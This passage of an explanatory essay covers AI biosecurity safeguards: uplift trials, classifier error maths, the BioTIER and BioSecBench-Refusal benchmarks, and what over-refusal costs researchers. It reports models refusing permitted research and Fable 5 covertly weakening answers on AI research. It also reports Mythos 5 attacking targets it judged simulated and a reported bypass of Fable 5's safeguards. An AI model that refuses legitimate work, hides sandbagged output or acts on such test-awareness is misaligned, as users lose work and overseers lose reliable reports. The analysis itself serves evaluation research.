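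A rigorous trial of a long task can take months or years, so its results usually understate what the newest model could do.

The model can also change during a trial. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more often while the interviewee's team was still designing its experiment, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If such a change reaches all participants at once during a trial, the results combine the effects of more than one version. People in the same group may also get different help if the change reaches only some of them. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available to researchers, but the results would still describe an old model.

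Vaccaro and colleagues propose to forecast uplift from quicker tests:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

Here each $B$ is a new model's score on a benchmark, and each $\beta$ is how strongly that score was associated with uplift in past trials. Developers would run a new human trial only as a spot check or when the forecast exceeded a set threshold.

Very little data exists so far to fit such a formula. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public studies contains nine uplift ratios from five studies, which used different tasks and kinds of participants. Benchmarks may also be poor predictors of practical success, since models that beat virologists on written questions didn't measurably help novices finish the laboratory trial's core tasks.

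### Results that outsiders can't check

Vaccaro and colleagues' table lists nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks. Only one, OpenAI's 2024 trial, released its data, and four don't give the number of participants. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, and the researchers didn't expect to publish three of them at all, for commercial or security reasons.

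Some of this secrecy is necessary. A full record of an uplift trial might include the best plan anyone wrote and the advice that improved it. Zhang and colleagues left out operational details for this reason. SecureBio likewise reserves one of its newer tests for independent assessments instead of licensing it openly, which also makes it harder for developers to train on the questions.

But developers also leave out details that would be safe to publish. One interviewee complained that model reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a detailed plan. An attacker would gain almost nothing from these details, but without them readers can't tell whether a test is more likely to overstate or understate the danger.

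Paskov and colleagues recommend tiered access, in which the public gets a general account and approved reviewers see more. Vaccaro and colleagues would have government institutes keep a secure register of study plans, and experts would review each plan before the researchers collected any data. This would stop a company from quietly changing its measure of success afterwards. Both proposals depend on who chooses the reviewers and whether those reviewers can publish a disagreement. Researchers can secure a right to publish by contract, but those who need the developer's model for their next study aren't in a strong position to insist on it.

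### What a pass and a fail can establish

Suppose a model passes a capability test if people using it stay below the level of concern. A pass is most convincing when the test is easier than the real task. If skilled, well-equipped people with plenty of time and an unrestricted model can't complete a simpler, harmless version of the task, an attacker probably couldn't complete the real one.

The 153-person trial was easier than an attack in some respects, but its participants were novices. The results are good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give beginners a large boost, but very weak evidence about what a virologist could do with a model from late 2026. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 Anthropic laboratory study that found no evidence of uplift, but it establishes even less because it had only eight participants and could have missed any effect that wasn't huge.

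When a model fails a safety test, the result is most convincing if the testers' task was harder than a real attacker's in the ways that matter. If hurried people with no special motive get dangerous help from a model with its safeguards on, a determined attacker probably can too. A test in which people only write a plan gives weaker evidence. Their success may justify stronger safeguards, but it doesn't show that an attack would succeed.

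One success in a safeguard test proves that the safeguard can be bypassed, but failed attempts, however many, show only that those testers didn't bypass it in the time they had.

A developer may have reason to take a failed test seriously even if the model seemed to know it was being tested. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

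Paskov and colleagues want policy to rest on several studies with different designs. The designs must differ because ten trials of written plans would all leave out the same practical work. The detailed descriptions that Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend can also help developers see when an old passing result is no longer useful. For instance, the models in the 153-person trial often got DNA sequences wrong. If a newer model reliably supplies the right ones, the old result no longer provides much reassurance about that step.

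## Why safeguards refuse legitimate requests, and how the errors are measured

When tests can't rule out that a model would help a capable misuser, its developer usually blocks the kinds of request that cause concern. Most people who send those requests have good reasons, so the developer has to watch for false positives (legitimate requests it blocks) as well as false negatives (dangerous requests it lets through). Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, and even the best possible classifier would make some of both.

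### Why some errors are unavoidable

In biology, harmful and beneficial projects share many steps. Growing a pathogen is a step towards both a live vaccine and a weapon, and a poisoner might want the same snake-venom components that led to the blood-pressure drug captopril. A question about a shared step can therefore have the same wording whoever sends it.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) places such questions in a "grey zone", where the harm in answering depends on who is asking and why. Users can explain their purpose, but an attacker can give the same explanation as a researcher. So training a model to judge whether a request seems legitimate doesn't solve the problem, and neither does using a classifier that reads the whole conversation.

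Suppose a system receives many requests with identical wording, and a share $m$ of them come from people who mean harm. The system has to treat them all alike. If it answers, it makes the wrong choice for a share $m$ of the requests, and if it blocks them, it makes the wrong choice for the other $1-m$. The lowest possible error rate is therefore

$$\min(m,\ 1-m),$$

which is zero only if all of the senders mean harm or none of them do. A better classifier can separate wordings that an older one confused, but it can't separate people who write the same thing. To do that, a developer needs information from outside the conversation, such as the identity checks that Wybitul proposes.

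Many false positives have causes other than this limit. A classifier may flag a harmless question because it contains an alarming word, or a developer may deliberately block harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. A more precise classifier can reduce these errors without information about the users.

### Why most flags fall on legitimate users

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate classifier will mostly flag legitimate users. For example, if ten of a million biology requests are malicious, a classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones will flag about 10,000 legitimate requests and nine or ten malicious ones.

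| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Legitimate | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,990 |

Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a flagged request is malicious:

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.095\%.$$

About one in 1,050 flagged requests comes from an attacker, and the rest come from legitimate users. A flag is still informative, because a flagged request is about 95 times as likely to be malicious as an average request, for which the chance is 1 in 100,000. But for half of the flagged requests to come from attackers, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 legitimate requests.

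A 1% error rate also adds up for anyone who sends many requests. If the errors were independent, a researcher who sent 50 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one wrong block. In practice the errors cluster by subject, so a virologist might see blocks every day while most biologists rarely see one.

Averages across all users hide this. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, that fewer than 5% of sessions were affected, included programmers and office workers who never mentioned a virus. Wybitul estimates that a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries, but it would affect nearly all the queries of someone who studies pathogens.

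### When blocking is still right

A safeguard can be worth having even if almost every block is a mistake. Let $m$ now be the chance that a flagged request is malicious, $\Delta p$ how much an answer would add to an attacker's chance of success, $H$ the harm from a successful attack, and $B$ the benefit lost by blocking a legitimate request. Blocking does more good than harm when

$$m \times \Delta p \times H > (1-m) \times B.$$

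In the example there are about 1,050 wrong blocks for every right one, so blocking is justified only if $\Delta p \times H$ is more than 1,050 times $B$. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a wrong block wastes $20 worth of a researcher's time and a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage. Blocking is then justified if an answer would raise the attacker's chance of success by more than about 1 in 5 million. If the worst outcome were a crime that did $1 million of damage, an answer would have to raise the chance by more than 2 percentage points. So a classifier with this many false positives is much easier to justify for biological weapons than for ordinary crime.

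The $20 figure may be far too low, because some blocked requests would have contributed to a treatment and nobody records the discoveries that didn't happen. At $20,000 per wrong block, an answer would have to raise the attacker's chance by more than about 1 in 5,000 to justify blocking it, which is much harder to argue for a typical question.

A block may also prevent less harm than it appears to. If an attacker can get the same answer from a textbook or a rival's model, $\Delta p$ is close to zero. Falling back to a weaker model reduces both the researcher's loss and the harm prevented, because the researcher and the attacker both still get the weaker model's answer.

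A developer also has to apply the condition separately to each extension of the blocked area. Otherwise, the most dangerous requests could justify blocking everything around them. Suppose the developer in the example widens the classifier until it catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly flags 20% of legitimate ones. Per million requests, it would catch 0.4 more malicious ones and block 190,000 more legitimate ones, or 475,000 for each additional malicious request caught. With the original $20 and $100 billion, the extension is justified only if an answer would raise an attacker's chance of success by more than about 1 in 10,500. That may be true of the riskiest questions in the newly blocked area, but it is unlikely to be true of all the questions there.

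### How Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the model passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company said it was no longer certain that this was enough. It was concerned that well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks, such as predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

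Anthropic later described this as blocking almost all biology queries, and said it had known that legitimate users would find it frustrating. It saw the alternative as delaying the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Programmers got the model sooner as a result, though the blocking mostly affected biologists.

Many of the false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the reasoning most fully for the company's cybersecurity classifiers. They block harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through. It also limits the damage when someone gets slightly past the boundary, because they reach only material that is probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any previous launch.

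The same post shows how one reported failure can lead to more false positives. On June 12, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, and Fable 5 didn't return until July 1. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so by its own account the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. It still trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the change would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Developers have a strong incentive to be too strict, because a visible bypass can take a whole product offline for weeks, while wrong blocks mostly affect users.

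On August 6, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a version based on rewritten rules, which had detailed exceptions for harmless uses. Experts inside and outside the company had commented on the changes. The company said that users would see far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework, and that doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical tasks.

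In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the improvement as 85% fewer interventions on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The first figure, from August, differs because it covers all biology fallbacks, including correct ones. Neither figure measures the share of legitimate requests that the classifier still blocks. An 85% cut would leave 13.5% of harmless biology questions blocked if the original classifier had blocked 90% of them, and 3% if it had blocked 20%.

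Professional biologists gained much less, because Fable 5 still passed dual-use questions to a weaker model. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.2, Anthropic lists drug design among the affected subjects and still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. These switches follow Anthropic's rules, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't remove them, though a vaccine researcher would still count them as false positives.

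According to the same page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including attached files and search results, so a user can trigger a block with text that someone else wrote. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output. It says this helps disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that biology is one of the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates. The company has evidently measured those rates, but the page doesn't include them.

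Anthropic's August announcement has no figure for false negatives either. The company said only that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research biology. Readers need both error rates to judge the update, because any developer can reduce false positives by blocking less. In the invented example, an 85% cut in false positives would reduce wrong blocks from 10,000 to 1,500. If the classifier still caught 95% of malicious requests, no more of them would get through than before. If it now caught only 85%, three times as many would get through, even though the cut in false positives would be the same.

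A developer might reasonably keep its false negative rates for each topic secret, since they would show attackers which topics to try. A single overall rate would reveal much less. False negatives are also hard to count in real use, because a malicious request that succeeds usually looks like ordinary research. To measure them, testers need a set of requests for which experts have already agreed on the right response.

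### BioTIER

SecureBio built such a set, a benchmark of 542 prompts called *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The benchmark has three risk tiers, each with a recommendation for who should get answers.

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
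|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the highest-risk topics | Only vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Research with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including 60 prompts close to risky topics | Everyone |

A model's "refuse" score is the share of the 398 prompts in the top two tiers that it declines, and its "permit" score is the share of the 144 harmless prompts that it answers. Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers. Three smaller AI models voted on whether each reply contained the requested information. Replies that contained it counted as answers even if they came with a warning, and replies that gave only general background counted as refusals.

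Refuse scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Permit scores varied much less, and most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The models that refused dangerous requests most often also refused harmless ones most often. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest permit score, 76.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 was next at 78.7%.

Most of the wrong refusals were of prompts close to risky topics, such as those about how pathogens evolve or the history of weapons programmes. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 33 harmless prompts, and 23 of them were among the 60 in this group. For Opus 4.7 it was 21 of 28. Marshall and colleagues conclude that these safeguards are too strict at the margin but don't broadly restrict biology. That is mostly right, but Sonnet 4.6 also refused 10 of the 84 prompts on ordinary subjects, or about one in eight, which is a high error rate for questions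 that aren't close to risky topics. The 10 included half of the prompts on protein engineering.

Strict models also answered some high-risk prompts. On one theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't identify, 36 of the 52 models answered all 12 high-risk prompts, and even Sonnet 4.6 answered half. A safeguard can therefore block harmless protein questions while allowing many requests on a topic that experts consider among the most dangerous. In such a case, a developer could reduce both kinds of error at once by changing which requests the safeguard blocks.

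The refuse score also depends on a policy for general users. More than a third of the prompts that a model should refuse come from the middle tier, which SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to use. A model with a perfect refuse score would block all of those requests from a virologist without special access. The permit score doesn't count these refusals, because it covers only requests that everyone should be able to make.

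Developers have begun to report BioTIER scores themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks Beam second of 13 models, with a refuse score of 64.6%. That high rank depends heavily on which models were compared, since eight Claude models scored above 90% in SecureBio's larger comparison.

BioTIER doesn't measure how much harm refusals prevent. Its prompts are single text messages, with no attempts to get past a refusal, so a model with a high score might still help a persistent attacker. It also doesn't check whether the answers are correct. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts, but some of those answers may have been useless.

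SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the strictest safeguards offer little practical security if anyone can download a highly capable and permissive model. Such an alternative reduces $\Delta p$ in the earlier condition. But SecureBio also estimates that closed models lead open ones by about four months. If that is right, blocking a request that only the newest models can answer well still delays an attacker, though the benefit fades unless open models become stricter too.

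### Legitimate research and hidden hazards

Many of BioTIER's harmless prompts are short conceptual questions, but working biologists often want a model to analyse data or design something. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on that kind of work. Fourteen specialists adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and wrote 46 "red-team" tasks, fictional requests that look like research but conceal a hazard. An agent usually has to examine an attached file, such as a genetic sequence, to find the hazard.

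Wintermute and colleagues ran every task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks, which contain a hidden hazard. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. This gap grew from biosafety level 1 to level 3 (the levels rank laboratory work by how dangerous the organisms are), so the safeguards were worse at telling routine tasks from hazardous ones when the work involved more dangerous organisms.

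Most refusals came from the provider's filter, which can block a request before the model examines the files. With GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of routine tasks, and the model declined only another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to the wording of a request rather than the biology behind it. Their evidence is that combinations with high refusal rates on one set of tasks also had high rates on the other (correlation 0.91).

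The correlation is weak evidence for that explanation, because a stricter filter will probably block more of both sets, whatever it responds to. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence, but it partly reflects how the specialists wrote the two sets. The routine tasks often contain words that sound alarming, and the specialists avoided obvious warning signs in the red-team tasks. The benchmark is good evidence that wording can mislead a filter. It doesn't show that filters do worse than chance on ordinary traffic, where many dangerous requests may be much less subtle.

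Wintermute and colleagues also don't claim that an ideal system would accept every routine task. They describe refusing these tasks as stricter than the safeguards at the journals that published the underlying research. The journals' standard seems fair for judging the topic, but helping someone carry out a method can provide more uplift than publishing it.

To test whether reasoning would help, the team asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok models correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when they were asked to do the work. But GPT-5.5 also rejected more legitimate research. In one set-up it rejected 20% of the routine tasks itself, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked. Asking a model to look for hazards may make it flag more of them in harmful and legitimate tasks alike. The sample was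 small because the filters had blocked so many tasks, so it's too early to say whether reasoning improves the balance between stopping misuse and allowing legitimate work.

GPT-5.5's measured error rate depends heavily on which legitimate requests are used to test it. It answered roughly 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless prompts, but it or its filter refused 44% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, it refused 57.9% of the requests written to be legitimate but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. BioSecBench-Refusal and *RefusalBench* suggest that over-refusal is a common problem for people who want help with research. SecureBio's July summary called it a minority problem among general-access models, which may be true for students with conceptual questions.

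The measured refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. *RefusalBench* reports a rate of 30.2% across all models and prompts when only outright and indirect refusals count, and 47.3% when partial answers and failures to respond count too. A biologist who receives half a protocol may consider it a refusal, even though a safety tester may see the same reply as a leak.

Testers who want to rank models also have to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error. LatchBio, a company that helped build BioSecBench-Refusal, later reported that Grok 4.6 had the best overall result it had seen on the benchmark. The overall score was a weighted sum of the hidden hazards a model refused and the routine tasks it completed. The weights set how many completed research tasks one refused hazard is worth, which is another form of the comparison between $H$ and $B$. People who disagree about that value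 could rank the same models differently even if they accept all the results.

### Safeguards that change after release

A benchmark score can become outdated within weeks because developers adjust their safeguards after release. Marshall and colleagues saw this when they retested four models on July 2, 2026, five to seven weeks after the original tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refuse score had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's score had stayed at about 95%.

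Permit scores moved by no more than about two points, so Google had made Gemini much stricter on dangerous requests with almost no loss on BioTIER's harmless ones. It apparently did this by adding a filter, since nearly all of Gemini's refusals now came from outside the model. This is good evidence that reducing one kind of error doesn't have to increase the other by the same amount. It doesn't show how much the new filter hindered researchers, because the permit score leaves out the dual-use work that many of them do.

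SecureBio began regular public tracking that autumn and soon found further changes, which it reported in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

| Model and date | High-risk prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 29 | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 5 | about 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | about 97% to 99% |
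| Grok 4.7, early November | about 80% | about 97% to 99% |

In October, Opus 5.5 answered barely half as many of the harmless prompts as the strictest model in the original study. Its permit score of 37.3% means it refused about 90 of the 144 harmless prompts. Only 60 of the 144 are near a risky topic, so it must have refused at least 30 of the 84 on ordinary biology. By November 5, that minimum had dropped to about two, although the actual number may have been higher.

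The improvement in Opus 5.5 is also better documented than the August update to Fable 5, because SecureBio measured both kinds of error. The model answered many more harmless questions and still refused almost every high-risk one. Someone using Anthropic's apps might have noticed less of a difference, because the apps usually pass a blocked request to another model, while SecureBio's method counts a block as a refusal.

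Grok 4.7 changed in the opposite direction. It answered about 34 more of the high-risk prompts than a month earlier, but its permit score rose only slightly because it had already been answering nearly all of the harmless ones. SecureBio attributes the changes in both models to the filters around them. A developer can adjust those filters without releasing a new model or system card, so users may have no other way to learn that the safeguards have changed.

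## What restrictions cost biologists, security specialists and AI researchers

Benchmarks measure how often a safeguard blocks legitimate work, but not how far each block sets that work back. The setback depends on what the person does next. They lose a minute if they can rephrase the question, but may abandon a project if their whole subject is off limits.

A safeguard can block the work or pass it to a weaker model that does it less well. When refusals are unpredictable, people also lose time checking on the model and redoing work it left unfinished. Some avoid certain research because they expect a refusal or a ban, and others switch to models with fewer safeguards.

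Researchers have carefully measured only outright refusals. Wintermute and colleagues, for example, found that AI agents refused between 7% and 74% of routine biology tasks. When a weaker model takes over the work, the published figures compare the models' performance, not what people achieved with them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of product management said Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than models such as Opus 4.8, which received the blocked requests at launch.

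The gap could matter much more for long projects, such as drug design, than for short questions. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 scored within four points of each other on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a virologist with a short question might hardly notice a switch between them. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports Anthropic's finding that its new model sped up parts of drug design about tenfold and produced promising candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. Ordinary drug designers couldn't use the ability Anthropic was advertising because of the biology blocks.

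Almost all the evidence on lost time, abandoned research and departing users comes from testimony. Testimony can show that these problems occur, but not how common they are, because people whose requests went through have little reason to write about it. Abandoned research is the hardest to count because there is no record of the questions researchers never asked.

### Biologists who turned to other models

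A bacteriophage researcher in Nigeria gave one such account. After a resurgence of Lassa fever, a viral disease endemic in the country, the federal government called for vaccine research. The researcher wanted to use the genomes of local strains to choose which parts of the virus a vaccine should present to the immune system, and asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for guidance. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, answered much more fully, and the researcher used it to design vaccine candidates for laboratory evaluation.

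So two companies' safeguards interfered with vaccine work that a government had asked for. The researcher found a substitute, so the account doesn't show that the project suffered. It also doesn't show that DeepSeek's advice was good, since the candidates still needed laboratory tests.

Constantinides and Quick (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, checked how well other models can substitute for a restricted one. In September, they asked several models to research how a soap-like compound helps remove human cells from patient samples. Laboratories do this in clinical metagenomics, which looks for infections by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, three of which were run at two reasoning-effort settings each. Quick, a molecular biologist, graded the reports.

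| | Grade at "high" effort | Grade at "max" effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 75% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 70% | No such setting |

This comparison uses one prompt and one grader, who also wrote the prompt. Two open models beat Opus 5, but only at a higher effort setting than Opus 5 had, and none did at "high". DeepSeek's grade differed by 25 points between its two runs, so the results can't rank the models. They do show that a biologist could cheaply replace this refused answer with a good one. DeepSeek's better report took three and a half minutes and cost five cents, while Opus 5's cost $2.15.

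The loss would also have been small if the refused request had gone to a fallback model. Constantinides and Quick used an outside service, where the refusal ended the task. If an app had passed the request to Opus 5, they would have received a report that Quick considered worth 75%.

The refusals were also erratic. Constantinides and Quick recall a week in which Opus refused a question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Wintermute and colleagues saw inconsistent refusals when they repeated the same tasks. Researchers who can't predict what a model will refuse have to try each task before they know whether to send it elsewhere.

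This is worst for people who leave an agent to work alone, because one refusal can make a task with many steps fail. If each of 30 steps had an independent 2% chance of being blocked, the job would have a 45% chance of stopping before the end. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, a biomedical researcher described leaving Codex, the company's coding agent, to work overnight before a deadline in August. It stopped with a biosecurity warning. The researcher then asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same warning.

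Several people in the discussion said that they couldn't get fuller access because OpenAI offered it only through institutions. A virologist in Taiwan paid for a personal account because the university had no budget for one, and reported that a question about the acidity inside infected cells was blocked. An immunology student in the United States who had already given OpenAI proof of identity said that the restrictions affected half of the work. If these accounts are typical, the restrictions most hinder people at small or poorly funded institutions, who also have the fewest colleagues to ask instead.

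The people who leave don't all go to models with weaker safeguards. The virologist said the policy was forcing them to move to other services, but didn't name any. A diabetes researcher in the same discussion was annoyed by delays from OpenAI's extra checks and planned to go back to Claude.

Some complaints come from people with a professional interest in safeguards. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, who helped create the BioSecBench-Refusal benchmark, on using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration." The benchmark's results support Boyle's complaint.

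### What security specialists lose

Security specialists began complaining within a day of Fable 5's release. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who said that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post if the subject was loosely related to security. Matt Suiche, who works at a security start-up, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a switch to the weaker model. This discourages programmers from asking for secure code, because they may get the better model if they don't mention security.

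Other blocks were deliberate. In a July post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic listed penetration testing, bug bounties and exploit development among the work its classifiers should block. A penetration tester attacks a client's system with permission to find its weaknesses, and a bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic acknowledged that security professionals do such work every day, and that it differs from crime only in who does it and with whose authority. Anthropic meant the classifiers to allow debugging, repairing known flaws, responding to attacks and taking malware apart to see how it works.

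So a defender could get help repairing a known flaw, but not proving that an attacker could exploit it. That proof helps a security team with hundreds of reported flaws decide what to repair first. The team also needs to test whether a repair works. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, describes this as a loop of finding, fixing and testing. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, written while the US government's June controls were in force, she argued that developers can't remove the ability behind the disputed results without making a model worse at repairing software.

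Those controls hurt defenders more than any classifier did, because they took Mythos 5 away even from organisations that Anthropic had already vetted. Some US organisations waited two weeks to get it back. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that specialists also feared companies would remove useful abilities from future models to avoid similar punishment.

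After Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier, Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the classifier was interrupting routine defensive work and that most organisations that need help would never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic had acknowledged the interruptions, but nobody has published how many hours defenders lost or how many flaws went unrepaired as a result.

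Moussouris argues partly from history that rules aimed at attackers can hurt defenders. In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies shipped browsers with weak encryption that attackers could break. In 2013, an international agreement on "intrusion software" accidentally covered the sharing of information that defenders need during an attack, and she helped renegotiate it. The encryption case is a loose comparison, because weak encryption exposed everyone who used those browsers, while a blocked request leaves a defender with the tools they had before.

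Suiche was more forgiving and thought a developer should start with safeguards that catch too many requests, then relax them over time. Anthropic relaxed its safeguards in September with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, while ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* described the same figure as a reduction in false positives.

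A 60% cut in all interventions differs from a 60% cut in false positives. If a session used to have five blocks, four of them mistaken, the first would leave two blocks, and the correct one might be among those removed. The second would leave the correct block and, on average, 1.6 mistaken ones. Neither report gives the number of blocks before the change, so users can't tell how often they will still be blocked. According to Digital Pakistan, the safeguards still restricted penetration testing and exploit writing, so people who do that work may have gained very little.

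Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users by then wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His company benefits when customers use several models, but his account fits what biologists said.

### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 showed a notice when it passed a biology or cybersecurity request to a weaker model. With some requests about AI research, it instead gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. According to a paragraph in its 319-page system card, it would do this when it detected work on developing frontier models, such as building the infrastructure to train them.

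Goldman reports Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But the affected requests would come from a small group. If AI developers sent 1% of all requests and every affected request was theirs, the safeguard would weaken 3% of their answers.

Hiding the limit made it more harmful to those users than a refusal would have been. Someone who sees a refusal can use another model, but someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days trying to make it work, or drop a good idea because the model's version of it failed. Users whose requests were never affected also had reason to doubt any poor answer about AI development. An outsider testing how well Fable 5 could do AI research would have unknowingly measured the safeguard's effect along with the model's ability.

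Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the model would become worse at the AI part of research on cancer and Alzheimer's.

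Neyshabur's examples probably overstate the policy's reach, since it was aimed at developing frontier language models and not at every use of AI in medicine. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere, so the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. His objection is harder to answer. Anthropic benefits when a rival AI laboratory works more slowly, whereas it gains nothing from a virologist's failed project, so outsiders have good reason to ask for stronger evidence of danger to justify restricting AI research than to justify restricting biology.

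Anthropic had defended the limit by saying that enforcing it through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". A written rule restrains only the people who follow it, so the company had some reason to add a technical safeguard, but this does not explain why it hid the safeguard.

Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, a day after the release, and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a longer statement explaining why the company had hidden the safeguard. According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so a developer needs time to make it robust. An invisible one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would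 now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as they did in biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers. AI researchers may therefore face a larger number of visible blocks in place of a few hidden failures. That still seems better for them, because they can work around a block they know about and report it if it's wrong. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

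### Testers who could lose their accounts

Outsiders who look for weaknesses in public models often have to break a company's rules, and the company may close their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven developers' policies and found that their terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive flaws. Longpre and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers.

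An artist tested whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars because Midjourney gave no refunds. The company also banned the artist's credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. A researcher who uses the same account for other projects could lose much more.

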